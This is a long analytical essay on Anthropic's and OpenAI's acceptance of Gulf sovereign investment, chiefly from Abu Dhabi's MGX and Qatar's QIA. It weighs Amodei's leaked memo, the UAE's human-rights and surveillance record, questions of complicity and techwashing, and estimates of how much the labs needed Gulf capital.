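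His answer was to accept whatever money he could get on his own terms and refuse the rest. The quoted passages state that intention, but they don't mention a limit on the amount or anyone outside management who would judge whether a request had gone too far. Anthropic would also need the most willpower to refuse when the most money was at stake.

Amodei had no such doubts about selling to the region. He described serving it commercially as "pure positive", with possible benefits for health and economic development. In a footnote of January 2025, he had also said that he wanted everyone to benefit from AI. His description may fit a sale to a hospital better than one to an interior ministry, where much would depend on how strictly Anthropic enforced its usage policies.

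### Did money override principle?

Summaries of the memo usually say that Anthropic's chief executive admitted putting money before principle. The Decoder's headline comes close to this, and Kurko called the decision an "ethical reversal" and an "about-face".

Some of Amodei's words support the summary. He gave the size of the region's capital as the reason for the change. He called the benefit to bad people "a real downside" and wrote that he was "not thrilled about it". He also wrote, "I really wish we weren't in this position, but we are." This language suggests that he had moral reservations about the decision.

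Still, according to The American Bazaar, he concluded that the decision had downsides "but we believe it's the right one overall". He also kept his published view that democracies must set the terms for AI. In the memo, he repeats the worry about military dominance in nearly the same words as his footnote six months earlier, and the limits he set on investment follow from that worry.

The principle he did reject, "No bad person should ever benefit from our success", is much stricter than anything in his essays. It is easy to dismiss because hardly any company could follow it, since any large business will have some bad people among its customers and shareholders. A more moderate principle, such as not giving authoritarian governments a large share in the profits of AI, would be harder to call impractical, and the quoted passages contain no argument against it.

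The summary also treats the money as an end in itself, while Amodei treated it as a means of staying at the frontier. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they doubted that it would develop AI safely. If they were right, a frontier without Anthropic would be more dangerous, and Amodei was weighing one moral aim against another. Otherwise, Anthropic wants to stay at the frontier just as any ambitious company would, and "money over principle" is a fair description. The memo doesn't show whether the founders were right, because Amodei took the value of Anthropic's position for granted.

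His remarks about the industry are more awkward for him than the line about bad people. Kurko quotes him describing a "race to the bottom" in which companies gain by getting "deeper and deeper in bed with the Middle East". He evidently thought it would be better if no lab did this, and then explained why his own would do some of it. This isn't necessarily hypocritical. A government can favour disarmament and still keep its weapons while its neighbours keep theirs. But someone who reasons this way ought to keep pressing for a limit on all labs, and be able to say how far he will go in matching his competitors.

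On the first count, Anthropic's record is mixed. Combs, in *Abu Dhabi's MGX participates in Anthropic's $30 billion Series G funding*, noted that in 2025 the company defended strict rules on chip exports, which annoyed Nvidia and Microsoft. It also still holds its general position, writing in *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* that "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment". But the rival it meant was the Chinese Communist Party, and export rules restrict where chips go, so neither position would stop a lab from selling shares to a Gulf fund.

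Amodei wrote that Anthropic needed to make up some of its disadvantage "while remaining less objectionable". This standard is relative, so if OpenAI or xAI makes a deeper deal with a Gulf state, Anthropic can go further too and still be less objectionable. The promise not to build data centres in the region is firmer, because anyone can check it without comparing Anthropic with its rivals.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei gave the uncertain outcome as a reason for "individual actors" to make sacrifices, but in 2025 he gave Anthropic's position as a single company as a reason it could not make this one. These views can both be true, since a sacrifice that changes nothing is hard to justify, but the second leaves much less for an individual company to do.

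Amodei admitted that taking Gulf money had moral drawbacks but judged that the benefits outweighed them. Whether he was right depends on how much Anthropic needed the money. He asserted that need but did not demonstrate it in the passages that outlets quoted.

### The investments that followed

Qatar came first. In early September 2025, about six weeks after the memo leaked, Anthropic announced a $13 billion round at a $183 billion valuation and named QIA in a long list of "significant investors". The company planned to use the money to meet demand from businesses, deepen its safety research and expand abroad. It did not comment on the Qatari state's role in the round. bne IntelliNews' *Qatar backs AI firm Anthropic in $13bn Series F* (2025) reported that the size of QIA's stake was undisclosed.

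QIA's known reasons for investing were commercial. Semafor's *Qatar invests in Anthropic's record $13B funding round* (2025) cites a person familiar with the deal, who said the fund saw Anthropic as a leader in AI for businesses and for writing software. QIA regarded large language models as infrastructure on which other companies would build, as they already do on cloud computing. Amodei had told his staff he wanted this kind of investor, though anonymous accounts of a fund's motives rarely mention non-commercial ones.

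Abu Dhabi had a more prominent role in the next round. Anthropic (2026) announced the $30 billion round on 12 February 2026, less than three weeks after Amodei's essay warned about data centres in non-democratic countries. The American investment firm Coatue and the Singaporean sovereign wealth fund GIC led the round, with MGX as one of five co-leaders. QIA took part again. Co-leaders usually commit more money than ordinary participants, so MGX, which is chaired by the UAE's national security adviser, now ranked among the round's most important backers. Anthropic named MGX without describing it, and said the money would pay for frontier research, product development and infrastructure.

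By May 2026 Anthropic had raised a larger round of $65 billion, of which $15 billion came from earlier commitments by large cloud companies (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic listed MGX among the significant investors but left out QIA, although Darasha, writing for Zawya, reported that QIA had taken part in this round and the previous two. The omission may only mean that QIA invested less than the funds on the list.

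This time Anthropic listed safety and interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model) first among its plans for the money, ahead of adding compute and growing its products and partnerships. The National reported that MGX repeated the list almost word for word in a social-media post and wrote that it was excited to continue supporting this work. An Emirati state investor was now publicly presenting its stake as support for AI safety. The claim is true in the sense that investment in Anthropic helps pay for everything the company does.

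In all three announcements, Anthropic explained what the money was for but did not discuss its source. Companies rarely discuss their investors' politics when they announce a round, and it would have been strange for Anthropic to criticise the governments behind two of its new shareholders. Still, its most candid explanation for taking Gulf money remains a message it never meant to publish. When Amodei discussed non-democratic countries publicly in his January essay, he wrote about their data centres but not their shareholdings.

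Anthropic appears to have kept its promise not to build in the region. When it announced the May round, it listed recent agreements for computing capacity with Amazon for up to five gigawatts, with Google and the chip designer Broadcom for another five, and with SpaceX for access to its Colossus sites. None of these suppliers is a Gulf company. Anthropic also promised to refuse any concessions investors asked for, but outsiders can't check this because neither Anthropic nor the funds have published what they asked of each other.

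Anthropic listed on the stock market in November. It sold 956 million shares at $83 each, above its target range of $70 to $78, and planned to sell another $26 billion of shares privately to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to WGCU. The listing itself raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). That total seems to include about $1.9 billion from the seven founders' sales of their own shares. MGX, already a shareholder, bought more shares.

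The total, about $107 billion, slightly exceeded the $100 billion that Amodei had given sixteen months earlier as a low estimate of what the whole Middle East could offer. In 2024, Anthropic's founders could turn away a buyer they didn't want, but since the listing, anyone who can trade on Nasdaq can buy the company's ordinary shares, including the Saudi investors it once refused.

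## The case against taking the money

Critics of Gulf investment in OpenAI and Anthropic say that it enriches repressive governments, makes them look respectable, and undermines the labs' credibility when they warn about authoritarian AI. Each charge can be true without the others. A secret investment, for example, would enrich a government without improving its image.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and the foreign-policy analyst Alexander Langlois object mainly to advanced chips and data centres in the Gulf, rather than to share ownership. Their criticisms of the Gulf governments apply equally when those governments are shareholders, but their warnings about computing power don't, because buying shares doesn't give a government chips or data centres. The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026) criticises the shareholding itself.

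### The governments behind the funds

The UAE allows no political parties, free press or open elections, and people whose speech causes "damage to national unity" risk life imprisonment or death, according to The Intercept. Toner told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in September 2025 that the country's one partly elected body has no formal power and that the state persecutes the families of dissidents. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, gives the UAE 18 out of 100. The US government is a close partner of the UAE, but the State Department's human-rights report for 2024 cited credible reports of disappearances, arbitrary detention, censorship and repression of people living abroad.

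Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026* describes a mass trial in the UAE in which most of the accused had been in prison since 2013 on similar or identical grounds. One of them, the human-rights defender Ahmed Mansoor, received a 15-year sentence. In January 2025 Lebanon deported the poet Abdulrahman Youssef al-Qardawi to the UAE, where Human Rights Watch thinks he faces a high risk of torture and an unfair trial. The UAE also resumed executions in 2025 after a pause of several years, according to Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights*.

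The Gulf states' surveillance record matters most for an AI company. Dubai's Oyoon project sends live video from thousands of cameras to a command centre, where software continuously runs facial recognition. *The Gulf's Smart City Future is Built on Total Surveillance*, by the rights organisation ECDHR, says the project has led to hundreds of arrests for "suspicious" activity, and that outsiders can't see the criteria behind them.

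MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, has links to surveillance. In 2019 the New York Times reported that the Emirati government was spying on people through a messaging app called ToTok. A year later Bill Marczak of Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital spying, tied the app to Sheikh Tahnoon and G42. A former G42 engineer told WIRED that AI analysed every voice, video and text chat on ToTok for what the government considered suspicious activity. The Intercept, which relays these findings, got no comment from G42. The engineer is a single unnamed source, but Marczak had connected the app to G42 years earlier.

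The labs' critics say much less about Qatar, although it is also a hereditary monarchy without political parties, and in 2024 it abolished elections to its legislative council after holding them only once. Qatar gets less attention partly because its sovereign fund, QIA, has no reported investment in OpenAI, and because the fund has no figure like Sheikh Tahnoon connecting it to an AI company accused of spying.

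Defenders of the UAE say this record leaves out how well the country is run. Computer Weekly's *Autocratic UAE gets democratic artificial intelligence* cites a report for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, which found that rising prosperity had given the ruling families a high degree of legitimacy. The unnamed head of a political consultancy told the magazine that free speech "is not an issue in UAE" and that citizens want to be richer and enjoy a good life. Many Emiratis may well agree. But it is hard to measure consent in a country that jails critics, and the prosperity rests on immigrant workers who, as Toner points out, have few rights and almost no say in politics.

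### How much the investment enriches Abu Dhabi

Anthropic's listing made it possible to value Abu Dhabi's gain at a public share price. The National reported that Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at the offer price of $83 a share. It was therefore worth almost $1.8 trillion at the first day's close of $97.17, counting shares that employees and others can still claim. Abu Dhabi's MGX had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion, roughly 1.1% of that value.

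The stake must be worth more than the gain, because the gain excludes what MGX paid. If MGX had bought all its shares in February 2026, when Anthropic was valued at $380 billion, they would have roughly quadrupled in value since then. A gain of $20 billion would then imply a stake of about $27 billion, or 1.5% of the company. This estimate is rough because MGX bought some shares earlier and some later.

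The gain is comparable to the stake of any one of Anthropic's seven co-founders, worth about $24 billion at the same close, and nearly six times the $3.5 billion that Abu Dhabi is spending to bring AI into its administration. MGX's profit on OpenAI is harder to estimate because OpenAI's shares don't trade publicly. Gulf News' *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* reports that MGX has added to that holding at least five times.

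Some of the $20 billion may belong to other people, since MGX also manages outside investors' money and has not said how much of the gain is theirs. The gain is also a paper profit, and the next day's fall in the share price erased about $2 billion of it. If Anthropic had refused the money, MGX would probably have invested it elsewhere, so Anthropic enriched Abu Dhabi only by the difference between its own return and that of MGX's next-best investment. With a return this high, that difference is probably still many billions of dollars.

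It is much less clear that the extra money leads to more repression. Abu Dhabi was rich long before it bought shares in AI companies. SMEX, a digital-rights group, puts the assets of Mubadala alone at more than $280 billion. A state that rich can already afford cameras, spyware and prisons. Jan Völkel, who monitors political change in the region for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, told Computer Weekly that the UAE had invested in AI partly for "increased repression", through more efficient online surveillance of journalists and critics. He was describing what the state gains from the technology itself, and dividends from AI companies would add little to that.

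A better argument is that enriching Gulf governments could help them stay in power longer. Governments that live on oil revenue can do without much taxation, and citizens who pay little tax have less leverage to demand a say in how they are governed. If income from AI replaces income from oil, the ruling families could keep this arrangement after the oil runs out. One stake in Anthropic can't achieve that, but it is part of a portfolio built for the purpose. The commentary site Tech Policy Press describes authoritarian rule in the Arab world as resilient and cites surveys in which support for it is rising. Any such harm would take decades to observe.

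### When accepting money makes a company answerable

A company can make a bad government richer without sharing the blame for what that government does. Complicity usually means knowingly contributing to a wrong that someone else commits. Selling bread to a burglar doesn't make a baker complicit in burglary, though a locksmith may be complicit if he teaches the burglar to open a particular door.

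Anthropic meets the knowledge condition, since Amodei conceded in the July 2025 memo that the money would enrich "dictators". It also chose the relationship by seeking Gulf investors in 2025. It is harder to establish whether Anthropic contributed to any wrong.

Whether taking the money is wrong depends partly on its source. Anyone who knowingly accepts stolen money is holding its victims' property. Abu Dhabi's wealth comes mostly from oil, so Ahmed Mansoor would have got nothing back if Anthropic had turned it down. One could argue that oil belongs to a country's people, and that rulers they can't remove have no right to invest the proceeds. That argument is serious, but it would also apply to nearly everyone who buys Gulf oil, and it gives no reason to single out AI companies.

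The objection to Gulf money is mostly about its owner's conduct. Charities face the same problem with disreputable donors, and often answer that they will put the money to better use than the donor would. That is a reasonable defence of accepting a gift, because the donor no longer has the money. It is much weaker for an investment, because an investor such as MGX expects to get back more than it put in, and so to have more to spend than before, however much good Anthropic does with the capital.

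A lab can still argue that its use of the money, on safety research for example, does enough good to outweigh the investor's profit. But the argument works only if the research would not have happened without Gulf money. If other investors would have supplied the same sum, the research would have gone ahead anyway, and the main effect of choosing Abu Dhabi as an investor would be Abu Dhabi's profit.

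Human-rights organisations approach the question through due diligence. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights ask companies to investigate the harms connected with their business relationships and act on what they find. Michael Kleinman, who directed Amnesty International's Silicon Valley Initiative, applied this standard to investors' money when he called it "disappointing" that venture-capital firms would accept funds from Sanabil, the Saudi state investor, which he described as "credibly implicated in serious human rights violations".

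His complaint was about Saudi Arabia and venture firms, but the standard is easy to apply to AI labs. A lab could meet it without refusing to deal with every authoritarian state, but would have to do more than admit that the deal has a downside. It would look into its investor's links to the surveillance of dissidents, decide what it could do about them, and explain its decision. Anthropic has not published an assessment of this kind, and it declined to comment to The Intercept.

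In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had stopped a large influence operation, according to enikos.gr's *Anthropic*, a Greek news report that draws on Agence France-Presse. Anthropic attributed the operation "with a high degree of confidence" to the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), where one of its investors is based. The operation mainly targeted the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, and used agents running on Claude to write documents, social-media posts and testimony about the war in Sudan. The UAE denies accusations that it backs the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces in that war.

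Anthropic said the agents posed as a Sudanese charity and wrote statements for two people, so that the UN would mistake a state's claims for those of independent local witnesses. They also compiled files meant to damage UN experts who had criticised the UAE's role in Sudan. The operation ran about 300 fake social-media accounts. Anthropic could not tell whether the testimony or the files had reached their targets or influenced any decision. The account is Anthropic's own, and the UAE did not immediately respond to it.

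If Anthropic is right, its product contributed more directly to Emirati abuses than its share price could. The agents produced the forged testimony, while MGX's profit would have paid for things the state could already afford. What a lab sells, and to whom, is therefore a better guide to its complicity in repression than how much its investor earns. The Intercept found internet records suggesting that G42 and MGX had both set up their systems to let staff use Claude. The records don't show what the staff use it for, and most of it may be ordinary office work.

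After September, Anthropic believed that the government behind MGX, a major shareholder, had used Anthropic's product to smear UN experts. Two months later, MGX bought more shares in Anthropic's listing. A company can defend taking money from an owner whose past it dislikes by pointing to its safeguards, but it is harder to justify continuing the relationship on the same terms after finding that the owner's government had tried to get around them.

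### Whether the investment makes the governments respectable

A famous investment can improve an investor's reputation as well as its finances, and MGX had already presented its stake as support for AI safety. After the listing, an MGX spokesperson called it a "significant validation" of the firm's strategy. On the day trading began, Abu Dhabi held an investment forum in New York, where an official from its investment office said, "We're privileged to have been associated with this story for a long time." The forum and the listing were unrelated, according to The National, but the official evidently thought the connection would impress American companies.

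Gulf News presented the listing to readers at home as a regional achievement and wrote that the Gulf had "helped write the early chapters" of AI. The article does not mention surveillance or political prisoners. Critics have this kind of coverage in mind when they talk of "techwashing", or using advanced technology to clean up a government's image.

Taking a state's investment gives it prestige as a side effect, but Altman has contributed more directly by choosing to recommend the UAE as an example. He suggested that the country could "lead the discussion" on AI policy and act as a "regulatory sandbox" for the world, a place to try out new technology under special rules. Zhang (2024) objected that his praise left out the main reason for the UAE's success, an approach that no democracy could copy.

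The UAE also takes on fewer obligations than its reputation might suggest. G42 has announced agreements to help several other countries develop "responsible AI". But a spokesperson for the Council of Europe, the human-rights body behind the first treaty to bind AI to human rights and democracy, told Computer Weekly that the Gulf states were welcome to join the negotiations and none did.

*Beyond Techwashing*, from the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, argues that image is only part of the problem. It treats the UAE's AI policy as a security regime, in which the state pursues technological progress while removing anything that might threaten it. If so, outsiders who praise the progress also help justify the security measures, even if they never mention them.

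The labs have two decent replies. One is that they add little to the respectability that others have already given these investors. American presidents have courted Abu Dhabi, Microsoft has invested billions in the UAE, and MGX has a stake in the joint venture that keeps TikTok running in the United States, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's MGX touts participation in Anthropic's $65bn Series H funding* (2026). But Anthropic is known for refusing things on principle, so its acceptance suggests, in a way Microsoft's can't, that even a company with strict standards sees no serious problem.

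The other reply is that cooperation can bring better standards to undemocratic countries. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from CSET, the Washington think tank that Toner led on an interim basis in 2025, argues that American partnerships with Gulf states can be models for "projecting democratic values" if they include transparency, accountability and security. Langlois, a critic of the current deals, also accepts cooperation in low-risk fields such as urban planning and healthcare. In *As Trump Embraces AI in the UAE*, Langlois asks that every deal meet a minimum human rights standard.

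Both of these proposals rely on conditions, and a sale of shares leaves little room for them. A contract for AI services can forbid particular uses and let the supplier cut the customer off, but an investor owes the company almost nothing after paying for the shares. The argument that engagement spreads democratic values may therefore help OpenAI defend its contracts in Abu Dhabi, if they contain such terms, but it gives little support to either lab's decision to sell shares.

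Nobody has measured whether the investments have changed how other governments, companies or voters treat the UAE. The public statements show that Emirati officials value the association and use it, so it can be counted as a benefit to them. But the statements do not establish that the labs have protected the UAE from criticism. Anthropic's September accusation probably drew more attention to Emirati conduct in Sudan than its earlier silence about MGX had diverted from it.

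### The cost to the labs' credibility

Anthropic's paper on the United States and China, published in May 2026, describes how the Chinese Communist Party uses AI to censor speech and repress dissidents. The Intercept pointed out in June that the paper doesn't mention that Abu Dhabi owns part of Anthropic. MGX had joined another Anthropic funding round in May.

Matthew Tokson, a University of Utah law professor who studies AI and security, told The Intercept that the UAE, like China, is "at the forefront of AI-based authoritarian surveillance". He thought the investment suggested that Anthropic's arguments reflected "a cynical policy position" more than a sincere attachment to democracy. In his view, AI companies talk about national security because it makes Washington less likely to regulate them.

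Tokson also said that he generally agrees with Anthropic about restricting chip exports to China. His position is consistent, because an argument can be right even if the person making it has mixed motives. An investment by MGX doesn't change how the Chinese government uses facial recognition, and readers can check claims about that use without trusting Anthropic.

Few outsiders can judge how soon AI will give a government decisive military power, or whether Anthropic would give up revenue to prevent that, so they have to trust the company on both. Platformer quotes Amodei warning that today's autocracies are limited by their need for people to carry out orders, and that autocracies with powerful AI would not be. If he believes this, he would presumably worry about any autocracy that is rich, technically ambitious and already watching its population closely. Readers who notice that he names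 China but takes money from Abu Dhabi may conclude that he is exaggerating the danger, or that he makes exceptions for investors.

Anthropic can partly justify treating the UAE differently from China on military grounds. China has its own chip industry, strong AI companies and a very large military, while the UAE depends on American chips and could not hope to dominate the United States. But in his 2024 essay, Amodei was also concerned about abuses inside authoritarian countries, and that concern applies to dissidents in the UAE as much as to those in China.

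Anthropic wants to keep China's military behind, but one of its investors, MGX, was co-founded by G42. The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, writes that US intelligence agencies learned in 2022, before MGX existed, that G42 had allegedly given Huawei technology that the Chinese military used to extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. The allegation predates G42's break with its Chinese suppliers, and owning Anthropic shares gives MGX no technology to pass on. Still, Anthropic might be expected to explain why MGX is an acceptable investor, and its paper on China would have been a natural place to do so.

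Amodei expected to be called a hypocrite. In the memo, he treated the accusation as a "comms headache" and complained that the media were "always looking for hypocrisy" while understanding little of the substance. Victor Tangermann noted in *Leaked Slack Messages Show CEO of “Ethical AI” Startup Anthropic* that the principles Anthropic wrote for Claude draw on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the Emirati government violates in many of the ways listed above. Anthropic had also presented itself as the more ethical lab when recruiting staff and customers. People who joined because they trusted its leaders' judgement have good reason to care whether those leaders apply their principles when doing so is expensive, and treating the issue as a communications problem doesn't address that concern.

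OpenAI's use of the word "democratic" creates a similar problem. The Preamble's *The Myth of “Democratic AI”* argues that OpenAI's partnerships with authoritarian governments contradict its claim to be exporting freedom. Toner made much the same point about Stargate UAE. The political consultancy head who defended the UAE to Computer Weekly expected OpenAI's models to follow local limits on speech. If they did, OpenAI would be supplying a censored service under a democratic label, which would damage its credibility far more than MGX's shares do.

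The best evidence against the charge is that Anthropic publicly accused the Emirati government by name while MGX was a shareholder and a stock-market listing was approaching. If the money had bought its silence, Anthropic would have said nothing or blamed an unnamed state. The accusation also answers part of The Intercept's criticism, because critics can no longer say that Anthropic condemns only China. The evidence would be even more convincing if Anthropic's policy papers treated the UAE as an example of the danger they describe and disclosed who owns the shares.

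## Whether the labs needed Gulf capital

Amodei's defence of taking Gulf money depends on his claim that Anthropic would find it "substantially harder" to stay at the frontier without it. That could mean that Anthropic would have run out of money, grown more slowly, or had to sell its shares to someone else at a lower price. Running out of money would have ended whatever good its founders hoped to do at the frontier, and slower growth might have reduced it. A lower share price would mostly have hurt the founders, staff and earlier investors, who would have owned slightly less of the same company.

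### What Anthropic's prospectus shows

By 30 June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and held $131.7 billion. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that thezvi quotes, concluded that the company had burned only the difference, $9.4 billion, in its whole history.

Investors had to cover roughly $9.4 billion of Anthropic's spending, the part that customer payments and interest did not cover. Its total spending was far higher, since compute alone cost almost that much in the first half of 2026, but customers paid most of its bills. Anthropic's cash also earned more than $1 billion in interest in those six months, according to *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026).

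Other companies have borrowed money on Anthropic's behalf. In these deals, a company set up for the purpose borrows money to buy chips and rents them to Anthropic, while Broadcom backs the debt. The first deal raised $35 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

The $9.4 billion shortfall in June 2026 also understates how much Anthropic had relied on investors before then. By thezvi's count, Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, so investors must have been covering a larger shortfall at the end of 2025, probably about $13 billion.

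The total value of the computing contracts this reserve supports is uncertain. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) points out that Anthropic blanked out the figure in its October filing. Journalists who added up the contracts arrived at about $807 billion. An amended filing in November put purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, with about half due through 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026).

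Anthropic can cancel some of these commitments. One of the largest contracts, with SpaceX, could cost up to $120.5 billion, at about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives, according to Hindustan Times (2026). Muppidi and Hirsch report that Anthropic can cancel it from 2027 with 90 days' notice. About $70.7 billion of the total fell due within twelve months of 30 September, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* (2026).

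Anthropic's June reserves would have covered that year's commitments almost twice over, but only about 15% of the full $900.9 billion. The rest has to come from future customers. Third-quarter revenue reached $17 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion. That is close to the next year's commitments, which don't include staff costs.

A supplier that builds data centres for Anthropic is relying on many years of sales, and a large reserve reduces its risk because Anthropic could draw on the money in a bad year. Anthropic may therefore have needed the capital it raised, even though its cash burn was low. But the low burn makes it unlikely that any single investor's money was indispensable by mid-2026, unless that investor had supplied a very large part of the reserve.

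### How much came from the Gulf

Neither MGX nor QIA has published what it paid in any of these rounds, but the sums that other investors put in allow a rough estimate.

MGX invested at most about $6.7 billion in Anthropic's February 2026 round, or 22% of the total. Shares bought at that round's valuation had roughly quadrupled by the first day's close, so an investment of that size would account for MGX's entire $20 billion gain on Anthropic. It probably invested less, because it also made money on shares it bought at other times. GIC, the Singaporean fund that led the round with Coatue, has invested somewhat more than $4.5 billion in Anthropic altogether, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC* (2026), a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources.

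According to the same report, the venture-capital firm Sequoia, one of the May round's four leaders, had invested $3 billion in Anthropic in total. MGX did not lead that round, so $3 billion is a reasonable ceiling for its investment in the round too. For QIA, the table below allows up to $1.5 billion a round, the average GIC would have invested over three rounds.

It is harder to set an upper limit on MGX's purchase in the November listing. The investor Brad Gerstner said his firm, Altimeter, wanted $5 billion of shares, five times the most he had ever put into a listing, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic $1.4 trillion IPO* (2026). The table uses $5 billion as the upper limit for MGX.

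For OpenAI's 2024 round, the table applies the same maximum percentage as for QIA's first Anthropic round. In March 2026, MGX can't have bought more than the final $10 billion portion that it helped lead. An equal split among the five co-leaders of that portion would have given each $2 billion. In November, the Emirati investors are assumed to have supplied no more than half, because SoftBank and several American firms also took part. The low ends are guesses of $100 million for an ordinary participant and $1 billion for a co-leader or anchor.

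| Round | Gulf investors | Estimated Gulf money | Share of the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2025, $13 billion | QIA | $0.1–1.5 billion | 1–12% |
| Anthropic, February 2026, $30 billion | MGX, QIA | $1.1–8.2 billion | 4–27% |
| Anthropic, May 2026, $65 billion | MGX, QIA | $0.2–4.5 billion | Under 1% to 7% |
| Anthropic, November 2026 listing and private placement, $107.3 billion | MGX | $0.1–5 billion | Under 1% to 5% |
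| OpenAI, October 2024, $6.6 billion | MGX | $0.1–0.8 billion | 2–12% |
| OpenAI, March 2026, $122 billion | MGX | $1–10 billion | 1–8% |
| OpenAI, November 2026, first $11 billion | MGX and other Emirati investors | $1–5.5 billion | 9–50% |

On these estimates, Gulf funds supplied between $1.4 billion and $14 billion of the $141.1 billion that Anthropic had raised by June 2026, or a tenth at most. The range leaves out the Abu Dhabi Investment Council, which The National's *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (2026) lists among the major backers without giving an amount. It also leaves out Mubadala's 2024 purchase, because the money went to FTX's estate.

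Amazon and Google have supplied Anthropic with much more capital than Gulf investors have. Amazon has invested about $18 billion and Google about $23 billion, according to Hindustan Times. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) puts Amazon's investment so far at $13 billion or more. Both sources put Amazon's total commitment at $33 billion. After the listing, Amazon owned 14.7% of Anthropic and Google 13.7%. GIC owned about 1% before the listing, and MGX probably holds between 1.1% and 2%.

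The terms of an investment matter as well as its size, and money from Amazon and Google comes with a business relationship. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon and $114.5 billion with Google, and both companies sell models that compete with Claude. Some of Google's remaining investment depends on performance targets. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that relying on companies that are at once its investors, suppliers and rivals could cause conflicts of interest. Amodei intended the Gulf funds to seek only a financial return, and an investor of that kind leaves Anthropic free to buy from any supplier.

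This is a fair argument for having investors other than the cloud companies, but not for Gulf investors in particular. More than 300 investors have backed Anthropic, according to PitchBook data cited in *Anthropic's $1.33 trillion IPO puts early investors in line for gains* (Singh, 2026). They include Temasek, a second Singaporean state investor, as well as many venture firms and fund managers.

### The decision as it looked in July 2025

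Nobody at Anthropic could have known in July 2025 that the company would hold $131.7 billion a year later. In the first half of 2025, it had $1.16 billion in revenue, spent twice that on compute and infrastructure, and made an operating loss of $2.1 billion. In 2024, it had lost almost $3 billion.

Anthropic's largest funding round in the previous year raised $3.5 billion in March 2025. Lightspeed Venture Partners led it and contributed $1 billion, according to Techzine's *Anthropic raises $3.5 billion with new funding round*, which put the total raised by then at $12.4 billion. That total seems to include only half of the $8 billion Amazon had promised, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Amazon-backed AI firm Anthropic valued at $61.5 billion after latest round*, so the full amount was probably around $16 billion.

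Later figures give a rough estimate of Anthropic's cash at the time. Investors had covered a shortfall of about $13 billion by the end of 2025, and operating losses in the second half of that year were about $6 billion. The shortfall in mid-2025 was therefore around $7 billion, which would have left Anthropic with roughly $9 billion. The actual amount could easily be a few billion higher or lower, because operating losses include non-cash costs and Amazon paid its investment in stages.

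If Anthropic had raised nothing more and kept spending at the same rate, it would have begun 2026 with about $3 billion, enough for perhaps three months. It therefore needed a large round of outside funding soon to survive, but this does not show that the money had to come from the Gulf.

QIA was the only Gulf fund Anthropic named in the September 2025 round. Even if QIA paid the full $1.5 billion allowed in the table, other investors supplied $11.5 billion, almost twice Anthropic's losses in the second half of the year. By the same rough count, Anthropic still had at least $16 billion after those losses, and would have had about $15 billion without QIA's money.

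Amodei wrote the memo before that round closed, and he had good reason to doubt that it would go so well. Anthropic was about to raise almost four times as much as in March, at three times the valuation, and investors had turned it down before. Singh reports that one of them was Iconiq, the investment firm that led the September round. Venky Ganesan of Menlo Ventures told Bloomberg that "almost nobody wanted to invest" in 2023, when his firm first did. Given that history, Amodei might reasonably have wanted to know whether another large source of money was available.

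Amodei was also planning for much larger sums than Anthropic needed that year. He estimated that the Middle East could offer $100 billion or more, which makes sense only if he expected the company's costs to rise enormously. They did, and by November 2026 Anthropic had raised more than $200 billion. Amodei was right about how much capital frontier AI would require, but at least nine-tenths of what Anthropic raised came from investors other than the Gulf funds in the table.

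For these reasons, seeking Gulf investment in July 2025 was defensible as insurance against other investors losing interest. The argument for accepting it weakened with each round. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) described demand for the May round as "relentless" and competition for existing Anthropic shares as "rabid". Those descriptions don't show how much demand went unmet, but a company in that position could very probably have replaced one or two funds that weren't leading the round.

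Whether Anthropic needed Gulf capital in February is less clear. Sequoia made its first investment in Anthropic at the start of 2026, so the company was still attracting large new backers. Divesh Makan, Iconiq's founder, said in April that he wished his firm had put even more into the September round. His remark is weak evidence that Iconiq would have covered QIA's share at the time, because the valuation had doubled by April and almost any investor would have wished the same.

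By November, Anthropic could sell its shares above its target range, so the argument that it needed Gulf capital had become very weak. MGX's role had meanwhile grown. It had no announced part in the September 2025 round, but it co-led the next one and then bought shares in the listing. If Gulf money had been a last resort, Anthropic would probably have used less of it as other investors became more eager.

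A defender of Gulf investment could answer that it is worth securing capital before a lab needs it. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from about 140% in the second quarter to about 45% in the third, and the company warned in its prospectus that it might need to raise money sooner than expected. Thezvi notes that Anthropic's bonds are rated one notch below investment grade. If AI shares fell sharply, venture firms might have little to invest, while a state fund with oil income could still buy. This is a sensible reason to keep a relationship with such a fund, though Anthropic would be relying on Gulf support when it would be hardest to refuse a request from the fund.

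### What refusing the money would have cost Anthropic

Doing without Gulf money in 2025 would probably have had a modest cost. Suppose Anthropic had turned QIA away in September and accepted a 10% lower valuation to attract other investors. Selling $13 billion of new shares would then have given away 7.9% of the company instead of 7.1%. The existing owners would have given up the extra 0.8 percentage points, but Anthropic would still have received $13 billion to spend on research and computing.

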